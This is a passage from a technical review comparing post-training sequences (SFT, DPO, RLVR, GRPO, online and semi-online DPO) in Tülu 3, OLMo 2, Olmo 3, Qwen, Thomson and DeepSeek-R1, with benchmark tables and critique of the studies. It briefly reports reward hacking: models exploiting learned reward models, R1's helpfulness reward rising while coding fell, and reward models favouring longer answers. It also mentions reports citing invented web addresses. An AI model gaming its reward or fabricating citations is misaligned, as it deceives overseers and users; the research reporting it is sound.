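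The 405B model followed a different pattern. DPO lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR raised it to 67.3 after 75 steps on the MATH training set. The overall average rose from 79.6 to 80.7. The MATH score was still rising when the team stopped training because it had run out of computing power. A late RLVR stage can evidently restore a skill that DPO weakened, if there is a suitable checker for that skill.

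Lambert and colleagues also ran RLVR on GSM8K directly from an SFT checkpoint and compared it with RLVR from the DPO checkpoint trained from that SFT checkpoint. Both runs reached the same training reward. At the same penalty strength, the run from SFT ended with a larger KL divergence from its starting point, and starting from the stronger model usually gave better test scores.

Each run measures KL from its own starting checkpoint, so the figure for the run after DPO excludes the change DPO had already made. The larger divergence in the run starting from SFT therefore shows that RLVR had less left to do after DPO. It does not show that DPO and RLVR together changed the SFT model less, which is what would matter for forgetting what SFT had taught.

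The team also tried an online form of DPO on maths problems, starting from a Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint and using a reward model to label pairs of newly sampled responses. GSM8K scores improved little or not at all and MATH scores fell, so the team dropped the approach without exploring it much.

### OLMo 2: the same chain at four sizes

Tülu 3 was built on Meta's base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training sequence to models that Ai2 had pretrained itself, using mostly the same kinds of data and some different settings.

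| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Gain from DPO | Gain from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 36.9 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 7B | 51.4 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 13B | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 32B | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 7.1 | 0.0 |

DPO added more than RLVR at every model size, and its contribution grew with scale. At 32B, RLVR left the average unchanged because a six-point fall in the safety score cancelled gains of two to three points each on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. Without the safety score, the average would have risen by 0.7.

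The results in the last column are hard to compare across sizes because the 7B and 13B models used PPO, while the 1B and 32B models used GRPO. The 13B model also had three RLVR runs in a row. After the first, on the full mix of prompts, Walsh and colleagues found that its maths scores were lower than those of an earlier development model, so they ran a second on GSM8K alone and a third on MATH alone. Adding stages until the scores look right tends to bias the results towards showing that extra stages help.

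### Delta learning

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced two main kinds of model at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Instruct models answer directly, and Think models write out a long chain of reasoning first. SFT for the Think models used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written by other models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Olmo team then used DPO for a new purpose, to improve the reasoning itself. Most developers of open reasoning models skipped preference training, which they associated with tone and helpfulness.

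Tülu's way of making pairs was a poor fit for this because it needed answers from a varied pool of models, and few available models showed their reasoning. The team instead took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong reasoning model from Alibaba, and the rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model of the same family. Nobody judged the individual pairs, so the method relies on the large model usually reasoning better than the small one.

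The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which holds that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than the quality of either one. Training Tülu 3's 8B SFT model on pairs whose chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an average score 0.4 points higher than training it on the official Tülu preference data, which had drawn on much stronger models. In another run, the chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that was worse than the SFT model at GSM8K, but the SFT model's GSM8K accuracy rose by 5.5 points.

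It sounds odd that a model can improve by preferring answers worse than its own. The direction of the updates makes it less so. SFT on a chosen response moves the model along the first expression below, and DPO moves it along the second, where $w$ is DPO's weight for the pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

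Suppose two responses to 17 × 24 begin with the same clumsy sentence and then compute 17 × 20 = 340, but one continues with 17 × 4 = 68 and the other with 58. SFT on the better response teaches the clumsy sentence along with the arithmetic. Under DPO, the two gradients cancel exactly over the shared opening, and the update raises the probability of "68" relative to "58". Real pairs rarely share an opening word for word, so the cancellation is only approximate. Over many pairs, the habits the two Qwen models share should largely cancel, so that training mainly teaches what the larger model does differently.

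Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a development version of the 7B model, averaging ten benchmarks.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo SFT checkpoint | 70.3 |
| More SFT, on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered scores on all ten benchmarks, even though the responses came from a model that scored 13 points higher. The team conjectures that these responses were weaker than the examples Olmo had already learned from. That is plausible, because the team had checked many of the earlier SFT answers for correctness but filtered the chosen responses only by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest that imitating text from another source can also cause forgetting,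 whatever the text's quality. The Olmo comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

The contrast can also teach a model to write needlessly long answers, because larger models write longer ones. In a fifth of the delta-learning pairs for the Instruct models, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, so the team limited the gap to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic-puzzle benchmark improved with more preference pairs up to roughly 75,000 to 100,000, then levelled off or fell, while scores on AIME, an American maths competition, were still rising. The team therefore treated the size of the preference dataset as a setting to tune.

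A comparison on a development version of the 7B Instruct model shows how much depends on the pairs.

| Preference data for DPO | Average of nine benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 83.2 |
| The OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 84.5 |
| New judge-rated pairs from stronger models | 55.4 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 | 82.3 |
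| Delta learning | 57.6 | 78.6 |
| Delta learning and judge-rated pairs | 60.4 | 83.0 |

Replacing the old models in the pool with better ones gained nothing, probably because all the answers were now good and the pairs had little contrast. Making the rejected answers worse on purpose helped. Delta learning on its own lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points, and adding the judge-rated pairs recovered nearly all of the loss. The Think models' DPO data contained only delta-learning pairs, which may be why DPO made them worse at following instructions.

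### Does reinforcement learning gain more after DPO?

For reinforcement learning, the Olmo team used about 105,000 prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked the answers to the first three kinds, and a judge model scored the chat answers, so the reward was only partly verifiable. The algorithm was a version of GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also discarded groups in which every answer received the same reward, and sampled replacements to keep each batch full.

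Ettinger and colleagues ran this stage for 1,000 steps on the 7B Think model, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. With the two starting checkpoints, that gives four models to compare.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
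| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

The full chain of SFT, DPO and RLVR has the best average. RLVR added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 directly after SFT, so the team's claim that reinforcement learning "yields greater improvements" after DPO is wrong on the averages. The DPO checkpoint's lead over the SFT checkpoint shrank from 2.6 points before reinforcement learning to 2.2 afterwards.

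The figures also don't show that RLVR gains less after DPO. The full chain scored 74.1, which is 0.4 below what it would have scored if the two stages' separate gains had added up. But each RLVR score comes from a single run. The team measured how much scores on most of its benchmarks vary when an evaluation is repeated. Those measurements imply that the difference between RLVR's gains with and without DPO first has a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, as large as the difference itself, before counting variation between training runs. The result fits the ideal case, in which the gains add up and neither stage makes the other more effective.

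Results on individual benchmarks are less consistent. Reinforcement learning after DPO lowered scores on both programming benchmarks and AIME 2024, and the model with DPO alone remained the best of the four on all three. Nearly half of RLVR's total gain after DPO came from IFEval, where two points of the gain recovered what DPO had lost. The learning curves also vary by task. On AlpacaEval, which reinforcement learning did not improve, the model that started from DPO kept its lead over the one that started from SFT. On OMEGA, a maths benchmark close to the training data, the two models ended about level. On AIME 2025, the SFT model nearly caught up.

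The two RLVR runs used different sets of prompts. Before each run, the team had the starting checkpoint attempt every prompt eight times and removed those it solved in more than 62.5% of attempts. This could have favoured either run, but the SFT model did about equally well when trained on the prompts selected for the DPO model, so the filtering probably had little effect on the comparison.

A more serious problem is that the full chain had an extra stage of training. The extra computation was probably minor, since at 32B a DPO run took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, while reinforcement learning took about five days on 224 GPUs. But the preference pairs also added information from Qwen3 that was absent from the run without DPO. The comparison shows that adding DPO helped, but testing the order would have required a fifth model, with DPO after RLVR, which the team did not have.

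### Lower entropy, higher pass@k

The DPO checkpoint had lower entropy than the SFT checkpoint but higher pass@k on both years of AIME, for k up to 32, the largest value tested. Each result fits a different one of the two predictions about an early DPO stage.

The two are compatible because entropy measures variety among wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose an SFT model answers 17 × 24 correctly 5% of the time and spreads the other 95% evenly over 50 wrong numbers. After DPO, it is right 20% of the time and answers 398 the other 80%. Its entropy over final answers has fallen from 3.9 to 0.5 nats, but its chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts has risen from 34% to 83%, so GRPO has the correct answer it needs to reinforce far more often.

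Pass@k is therefore the more informative measurement here, though 32 attempts on two sets of maths problems do not establish what happens in other subjects or with hundreds of attempts. Olmo 3 also filtered out easy prompts and replaced groups that gave no training signal, which reduced the usual harm from low entropy. An early DPO stage might do more harm to a simpler GRPO run on unfiltered prompts.

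The results for the Instruct models give another reason not to choose a starting checkpoint by its score. Limiting the length of chosen responses lowered scores after DPO, particularly in maths, but after reinforcement learning the model trained on shorter responses performed better, and its training was steadier. The team suspects this happened because the 7B run limited each response to 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can fit more useful reasoning within that limit. If so, the advantage might disappear with a higher limit.

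### What a longer reinforcement learning stage changed

The first 32B Think model had 750 steps of reinforcement learning. After releasing it, the team continued the run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, reaching 2,300 steps in total. They released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps (Olmo 3) | RL, 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
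| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (less familiar constraints) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

DPO improved most scores at this size too, but both instruction-following scores dipped. (A separate summary by Ettinger and colleagues reports a smaller fall on IFEval, from 83.7 to 82.3.) Reinforcement learning, which trained directly on checkable instructions, more than made up the loss. The dip doesn't seem inherent to DPO, which had raised Tülu 3's IFEval score at 8B by more than eight points, using preference pairs that included many aimed at instruction following.

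Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came late in training. IFBench gained 13 points in the first 750 steps and another 20 in the extension, while AIME 2025 gained about 2 and then nearly 6. Performance had not levelled off when the compute ran out. Tülu 3's gain of only 0.4 points from RLVR at 8B is therefore weak evidence of what the stage can do with more prompts, longer responses and a base model better prepared for reasoning. Similarly, a ranking of starting points after 1,000 steps might not hold at 2,300.

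The longer run also reversed some of the gains from DPO. DPO had raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but that gain was gone by the end of the extension, even though about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were chat prompts with a judge's score as the reward. The improvement on PopQA also disappeared, while scores on AIME, OMEGA and ZebraLogic kept rising. The 32B Instruct model, which had a separate reinforcement learning run, shows a similar trade-off. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 35.2 after DPO to 67.8, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8.

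Losses of this kind are unsurprising without a KL penalty, and they are the best evidence in Ai2's data for ending with a preference stage. A short round of DPO after the long reinforcement learning run might restore the chat score, but it might also undo some of the gains in instruction following, as the first round did.

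## Offline DPO followed by online preference training

Olmo 3's DPO and reinforcement learning stages differed in both the source of their responses and their feedback. Other teams have followed DPO with an online stage that uses much the same preference signal, which comes closer to isolating the effect of sampling from the model.

In the ideal case it adds nothing. Suppose both stages optimise the same reward, with penalty strengths $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and the second stage takes the first stage's model as its reference. The chain then reaches the same policy as a single run with a weaker penalty $\beta$, where

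$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.4$, the single run would need $\beta = 0.08$. If a chain outscores a single online run at $\beta = 0.4$, that may simply be because the chain could move further from the SFT model.

### Easy pairs for DPO, hard prompts for PPO

Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, designed a training sequence to account for DPO's sensitivity to mislabelled pairs. People are more likely to pick the wrong response when the two are of similar quality. In more than half of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, Gou and Nguyen's reward model scores the two responses less than one point apart, and its scores match the human label less often on these pairs.

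"Mixed Preference Optimization" started from Llama 2 7B, ran SFT and trained a reward model. It then sampled two responses to each prompt from the SFT model. Pairs whose reward scores differed by more than a threshold went into an easy set. For the other pairs, only the prompts were kept, in a hard set. On HH-RLHF, a threshold of 2 gave about 20,000 easy pairs and 60,000 hard prompts. DPO trained on the easy pairs. PPO then continued from the DPO model on the hard prompts, with the DPO model as the reference for the KL penalty. The same reward model labelled the pairs for DPO and scored the samples for PPO.

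The table gives the average score from that reward model on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise.

| Training after SFT | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| DPO on the full dataset | 1.50 | 2.91 |
| PPO on the full dataset | 2.51 | 3.46 |
| DPO, then PPO, threshold of 1 | 2.22 | 3.57 |
| DPO, then PPO, threshold of 2 | 2.80 | 3.78 |
| PPO, then DPO | 2.32 | not tested |
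| DPO, then PPO with the SFT model as reference | 1.92 | not tested |

The chain beat PPO on both datasets with a threshold of 2. With a threshold of 1, it lost to PPO on HH-RLHF, although its PPO stage also had only half as many prompts.

PPO trains a model to score highly on this reward model, so the scores could be inflated, but other judges also preferred the chain. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the chain's responses on 38.6% of HH-RLHF prompts and PPO's on 22.4%. On TL;DR, the split was 64.0% to 9.4%. Three human judges preferred the chain on 62% of 50 helpfulness prompts and PPO on 19%. On 50 harmlessness prompts, they judged 78% of comparisons to be ties, possibly because the usual answer is a brief apology that leaves little to improve.

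The baselines make the size of the gain hard to trust. In a published sample, the DPO model's recipe for an Italian sandwich repeatedly says to slice the bread and put it in the refrigerator, which suggests poor training. Gou and Nguyen also report two different scores for DPO on the full HH-RLHF dataset, 1.50 and 1.86. On that dataset they used penalty strengths of 0.1 for DPO and 0.4 for PPO, as in the example above, and they report no PPO run with a weaker penalty. Some of the chain's advantage over PPO may therefore come from its greater freedom to move away from the starting model.

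The choice of reference model mattered more than any other design choice. When the PPO stage kept the SFT model as its reference, the score fell from 2.80 to 1.92, well below the score for PPO alone. A loss of this kind is expected from the ideal case, in which penalizing divergence from the SFT model erases the effect of the earlier stage.

Reversing the stages lowered the score to 2.32. Gou and Nguyen attribute the original order's higher score to its progression from easy to hard material, but there are two simpler explanations. The preference pairs came from the SFT model, so they were on-policy for DPO only when DPO went first. The original order also ends with PPO, which directly maximises the score in the table.

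### The same preferences, new samples

Swamy and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling more cleanly by using the DPO loss for both stages. They used TL;DR and Pythia, a family of small open models, at sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained an offline DPO model and a reward model from the same SFT checkpoint and the same set of about 93,000 preference pairs.

The online stage was run once from the SFT model and once from the offline DPO model. In each run, the starting model generated 25 summaries of each post and served as the reference. The reward model ranked the summaries, and the best was paired with the worst. The loss, settings and number of updates matched those of offline DPO, so the runs differed only in their training pairs.

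Online DPO from the SFT model beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o on 600 posts. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data. Running online DPO after offline DPO used no new human judgements and raised the win rate again, by more than a second pass over the original pairs did.

This is puzzling, because the reward model can only pass on information that was already in the pairs. The team tried several explanations:

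- **More samples might make the optimisation easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage barely changed the win rate.
- **The reward model might benefit more from varied data.** The team replaced the human preference data with pairs sampled only from the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from the offline DPO model still helped.
- **Reward models might generalise better than policies.** The separate reward model did rank unseen pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and it was also better at picking the best of many samples. But this leaves open why two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs should differ.

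In the second test, when the preference data already came from the SFT model, an online stage starting from that model only matched offline DPO, because it labelled the same kind of response again. The gain came from sampling again after DPO had changed the model.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that online training helps because judging a response is easier than writing one. If so, it should stop helping on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. They tested this by asking for two-word summaries, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it could copy it out, so judging is no easier than writing. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test, while another pass of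 offline DPO helped slightly.

Coverage could also explain the result of the two-word test. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed set of preference pairs covers much more of what the model might write, and new samples add less. Both explanations predict the same result. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage, but all of this evidence comes from small models summarising Reddit posts.

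### How often to sample again

Researchers use "online" for different practices. Swamy's team used it for training in which all the samples for a stage were drawn before that stage began. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call that offline training, and call training fully online only if the model draws new samples after every update. They use "semi-online" for the middle case, where the model that generates the samples is refreshed every few updates.

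They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on maths problems and on chat prompts. For maths, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair combined the best with the worst. On each task, every regime used the same source of reward, so the DPO runs differed mainly in how old their samples were.

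| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
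| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first two benchmarks test maths, and the last two use different versions of GPT-4 to compare chat responses. Offline DPO achieved roughly half the gain of online DPO on all four.

The running example suggests why old samples become less useful. Suppose the starting model often computes 17 × 4 as 58. Training on a fixed set of preference pairs can correct this error. If the model then starts to add 340 and 68 incorrectly, a new batch of samples would include that mistake, which the old pairs don't cover.

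On maths tasks, refreshing the model that generates responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after each one. Less frequent refreshing makes training more efficient, because developers can generate a large batch of responses in parallel while training continues. On chat tasks, training was unstable with an interval of 100. An interval of 10 nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but scored seven points lower on Arena-Hard. Neither online DPO nor GRPO was clearly better overall.

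Online training had its own problems. Entropy fell sharply in the online and semi-online maths runs. In some maths runs that kept the original reference model, responses became very short and accuracy dropped. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so the team selected checkpoints by a score that corrected for length.

Sampling from the current model also did not prevent forgetting when the reward changed. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on maths and chat in sequence. With maths first, the model scored 33.3 on MATH-500, so the chat stage had erased the gains from the maths stage. With chat first, it scored 54.7, and its AlpacaEval score was higher than after chat training alone. The order mattered a great deal here, but the two stages used different rewards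 and prompts.

### Qwen2.5 and Thomson: DPO as a cheap start

In larger pipelines, the DPO and online stages often teach different things. Alibaba trained its 2024 Qwen2.5 models with SFT on more than a million examples, then offline DPO, then online GRPO. The DPO stage covered skills that a reward model judges poorly, such as maths, coding and following precise instructions. The team sampled responses from the SFT model, checked them, and made about 150,000 preference pairs, each with a response that passed and one that failed. The GRPO stage then used a reward model to train for qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and conciseness.

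Many later pipelines do roughly the opposite, leaving checkable tasks to the online stage. Alibaba published scores for the finished models but no comparison with either stage removed, so the gains it reports in human preference, long-text generation and instruction following can only be attributed to post-training as a whole.

The Thomson models, which Chen and colleagues described in August 2026, went through two DPO stages before reinforcement learning. The team started from open Qwen models that had already been post-trained, adjusted their values and continued pretraining them on legal, tax and news documents. It skipped a separate SFT stage because SFT had quickly damaged the models' general abilities. Instead, it added an SFT term to the DPO loss, with a high weight for tasks that have one correct answer or a strict format and a weight near zero for matters of style.

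The first DPO stage used data ranging from maths and safety to questions generated from the company's own documents, in proportions set by an automated search. After this stage, multilingual scores were 9% higher and reasoning scores 5% higher, but coding and writing scores had each fallen by about 3%.

The second stage prepared the model for long research tasks, in which it plans an investigation, searches for documents and writes a report with citations. The team recorded complete research sessions and picked out important decisions. Several models then continued from the same point in a session, so the two responses in a pair differed only in that decision. In some pairs, the rejected response was written from memory and the chosen one began with a search. A typical report written from memory cited seven invented web addresses. In other pairs, the chosen response was the one whose claims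 had better support in the documents, or the plan from a stronger model.

This stage used contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, with a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate to preserve what the model had learned in the first stage. It ran for 67 updates, compared with 382 in the first stage. Reinforcement learning came next, first on single steps and then on complete research sessions. It used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens, and had no KL penalty.

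The team's evidence that DPO gives reinforcement learning a better start is the rise in reward@k mentioned earlier. Reward@k is the expected best reward among $k$ samples. If three responses to a prompt earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, reward@1 is their mean, 0.5. Reward@2 is the average of the higher reward in each of the three possible pairs, 0.7, and reward@3 is the highest of all three rewards, 0.8.

Chen and colleagues measured reward@k on prompts held back from DPO, covering summarisation, everyday professional questions, citation quality and questions about the model's identity. The gain appeared in all four groups, and the DPO model's scores kept rising with $k$, so it was not just repeating one answer. This is good evidence of a better starting point for reinforcement learning. But reward@k describes the model before that training, and the Olmo 3 results showed that an initial lead can shrink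 as training proceeds. The DPO data also included responses from other models, so the improvement cannot be credited to the DPO method alone.

### Whether a good online method needs DPO first

If an online method gains about twice as much as offline DPO from the same reward, a developer might reasonably skip the offline stage. The controlled experiments mostly support this when the two stages share a signal. Swamy's team got a large gain from online DPO straight after SFT, and the runs by Lanchantin and colleagues reached their best scores without an extra offline stage. Semi-online DPO with an interval of 100 effectively starts with a short offline stage, because its first 100 updates use the starting model's samples, but this made no noticeable difference in maths.

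But these runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained with repeated rounds of SFT and DPO. They show that a model already trained with DPO can go straight to online training on a new task, but not that a model trained only with SFT can.

Gou and Nguyen provide the most direct evidence on the other side, since their chain beat PPO from the same SFT model. A fair test would give PPO a weaker penalty and as much tuning as the chain. For online DPO, the evidence lacks a comparison, starting from SFT, of an offline stage followed by an online stage against two online stages. If the two online stages did better, the offline stage would be useful mainly for saving computation.

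Even then, the compute saved by starting offline could be worthwhile. Offline DPO used far less compute than PPO in Tülu 3's comparison. A developer with a fixed compute budget might do better with an offline stage and a short online one than with online training throughout, particularly for research agents, whose samples are long and take a lot of compute to generate.

The case for DPO is stronger when its pairs contain something the model would rarely produce on its own. The Qwen3 responses in Olmo 3's four-way comparison may be one example, and Thomson's identity questions are a simpler one. A model built on Qwen may almost never call itself Thomson, so even a well-tuned online stage would have few or no correct answers to reinforce. A small set of preference pairs can supply the name directly.

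## DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Llama-Nemotron and Llama 4: reasoning first, preferences later

Ai2's long reinforcement learning run on Olmo 3.1 erased the chat gains that DPO had brought earlier. One way to avoid such a loss is to teach reasoning first and leave instruction following, tone and general helpfulness until the end. DeepSeek, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Meta all published recipes of this kind in the first half of 2025. The later stages may then weaken maths and coding skills. All but Meta published scores from before and after those stages, which give some idea of the loss. None of the four published a run with the order reversed, and DeepSeek has since changed its recipe.

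### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and was trained with GRPO alone, without SFT. It received rewards for correct answers in maths, coding and logic, which programs checked, and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks, including process reward models, because it had seen models exploit them in large runs. Over 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

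The KL penalty barely restrained this run. Its strength was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps, which in effect split the run into 26 short stages. If each stage had reached its ideal solution, the result would match a single run with a penalty 26 times weaker, about 0.00004, by the formula for chained stages with the same reward.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

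1. SFT on a few thousand long examples. The team sampled correct solutions from R1-Zero, then used human annotators and another DeepSeek model to rewrite them in a more natural style. The resulting checkpoint is Dev1.
2. GRPO on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This gave Dev2.
3. SFT on about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, drawn from Dev2, and 200,000 other examples, including writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. This gave Dev3.
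4. GRPO for 1,700 steps, which gave R1. Programs scored the reasoning tasks as before. Only in the last 400 steps did the team add general prompts, which two reward models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The third stage, like the earlier SFT stage, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from Dev2, so Dev2's reasoning carried over only through the samples it had generated.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (first SFT) | Dev2 (reasoning GRPO) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (final GRPO) |
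|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
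| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

Dev1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but is much worse at maths. Guo and colleagues call this a partial degradation and attribute it to the small dataset. "Degradation" is a slightly odd word here, since Dev1 never had R1-Zero's weights. It is a base model fine-tuned on a few thousand cleaned-up solutions, and its 59.0% on AIME is a large gain over the 15.6% that R1-Zero scored at the start of its training.

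The reasoning GRPO stage raised AIME by 15 points and Aider-Polyglot by 19, but did little to improve general chat, leaving IFEval almost unchanged and lowering Arena-Hard by nearly 4. This stage used a very loose clipping range, with $\varepsilon$ at 10. A token's probability could rise to 11 times its starting value before clipping removed its gradient, compared with 1.2 times at the more usual setting of 0.2. The team found that lower values cut off the gradients of too many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept responses in one language and left maths scores about the same, but made coding slightly worse.

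Dev3 matched or beat Dev2 on nearly every maths and coding test, despite restarting from the base model. The samples evidently carried over most of what the model had learned from reinforcement learning. The other 200,000 examples probably explain much of the improvement in instruction following and code editing. The losses were on knowledge tests, where C-Eval fell 5.5 points and SimpleQA fell 3.3, but both scores recovered in the final stage.

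In that final stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. Only three of the 20 benchmarks in the full table fell: two versions of MMLU by 0.2 points each, and a Chinese test of factual knowledge by 3.2. Guo and colleagues describe the gains in maths and coding as marginal, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283, which is more than marginal. These figures suggest that a late preference stage does almost no harm to other skills, but they cover the whole stage, and the preference rewards were added only after 1,300 steps of further training. The team published no checkpoint from that point, so the early steps may have added reasoning skill that the last 400 partly took away.

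When DeepSeek trained R1 with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept climbing while performance on Codeforces fell. Because of this reward hacking, DeepSeek kept this part of the stage short. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary of a response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it, while the harmlessness model scored the reasoning as well.

R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on CNMO or GPQA. Preference training did not cause the gap, because Dev2 was already well behind on both benchmarks before any preference rewards, and the later stages narrowed the gap. A more likely explanation is that R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning. Its run took 101,000 GPU hours, against 41,000 for R1's training, and in roughly the last fifth of that run the team let responses grow to 65,536 tokens, twice the limit in R1's first reinforcement learning stage.

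### Qwen3

Alibaba's recipe resembles DeepSeek's, but each stage continues from the last. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models that can either write out long reasoning before they answer (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). The two largest models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages.

The first stage was SFT on long solutions by QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model. The team dropped problems that an ordinary chat model could solve without reasoning, along with solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. It deliberately used few examples and training steps, to teach the form of long reasoning and leave the improvement in accuracy to reinforcement learning.

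Qwen3's next stage was GRPO on only 3,995 problems. The team chose problems that were new to the model and as hard as possible while still being learnable, which is consistent with the earlier formula for groups without a signal. It also kept entropy steady or slowly rising. In 170 steps, the 235-billion-parameter model went from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, but it started from a much lower score.

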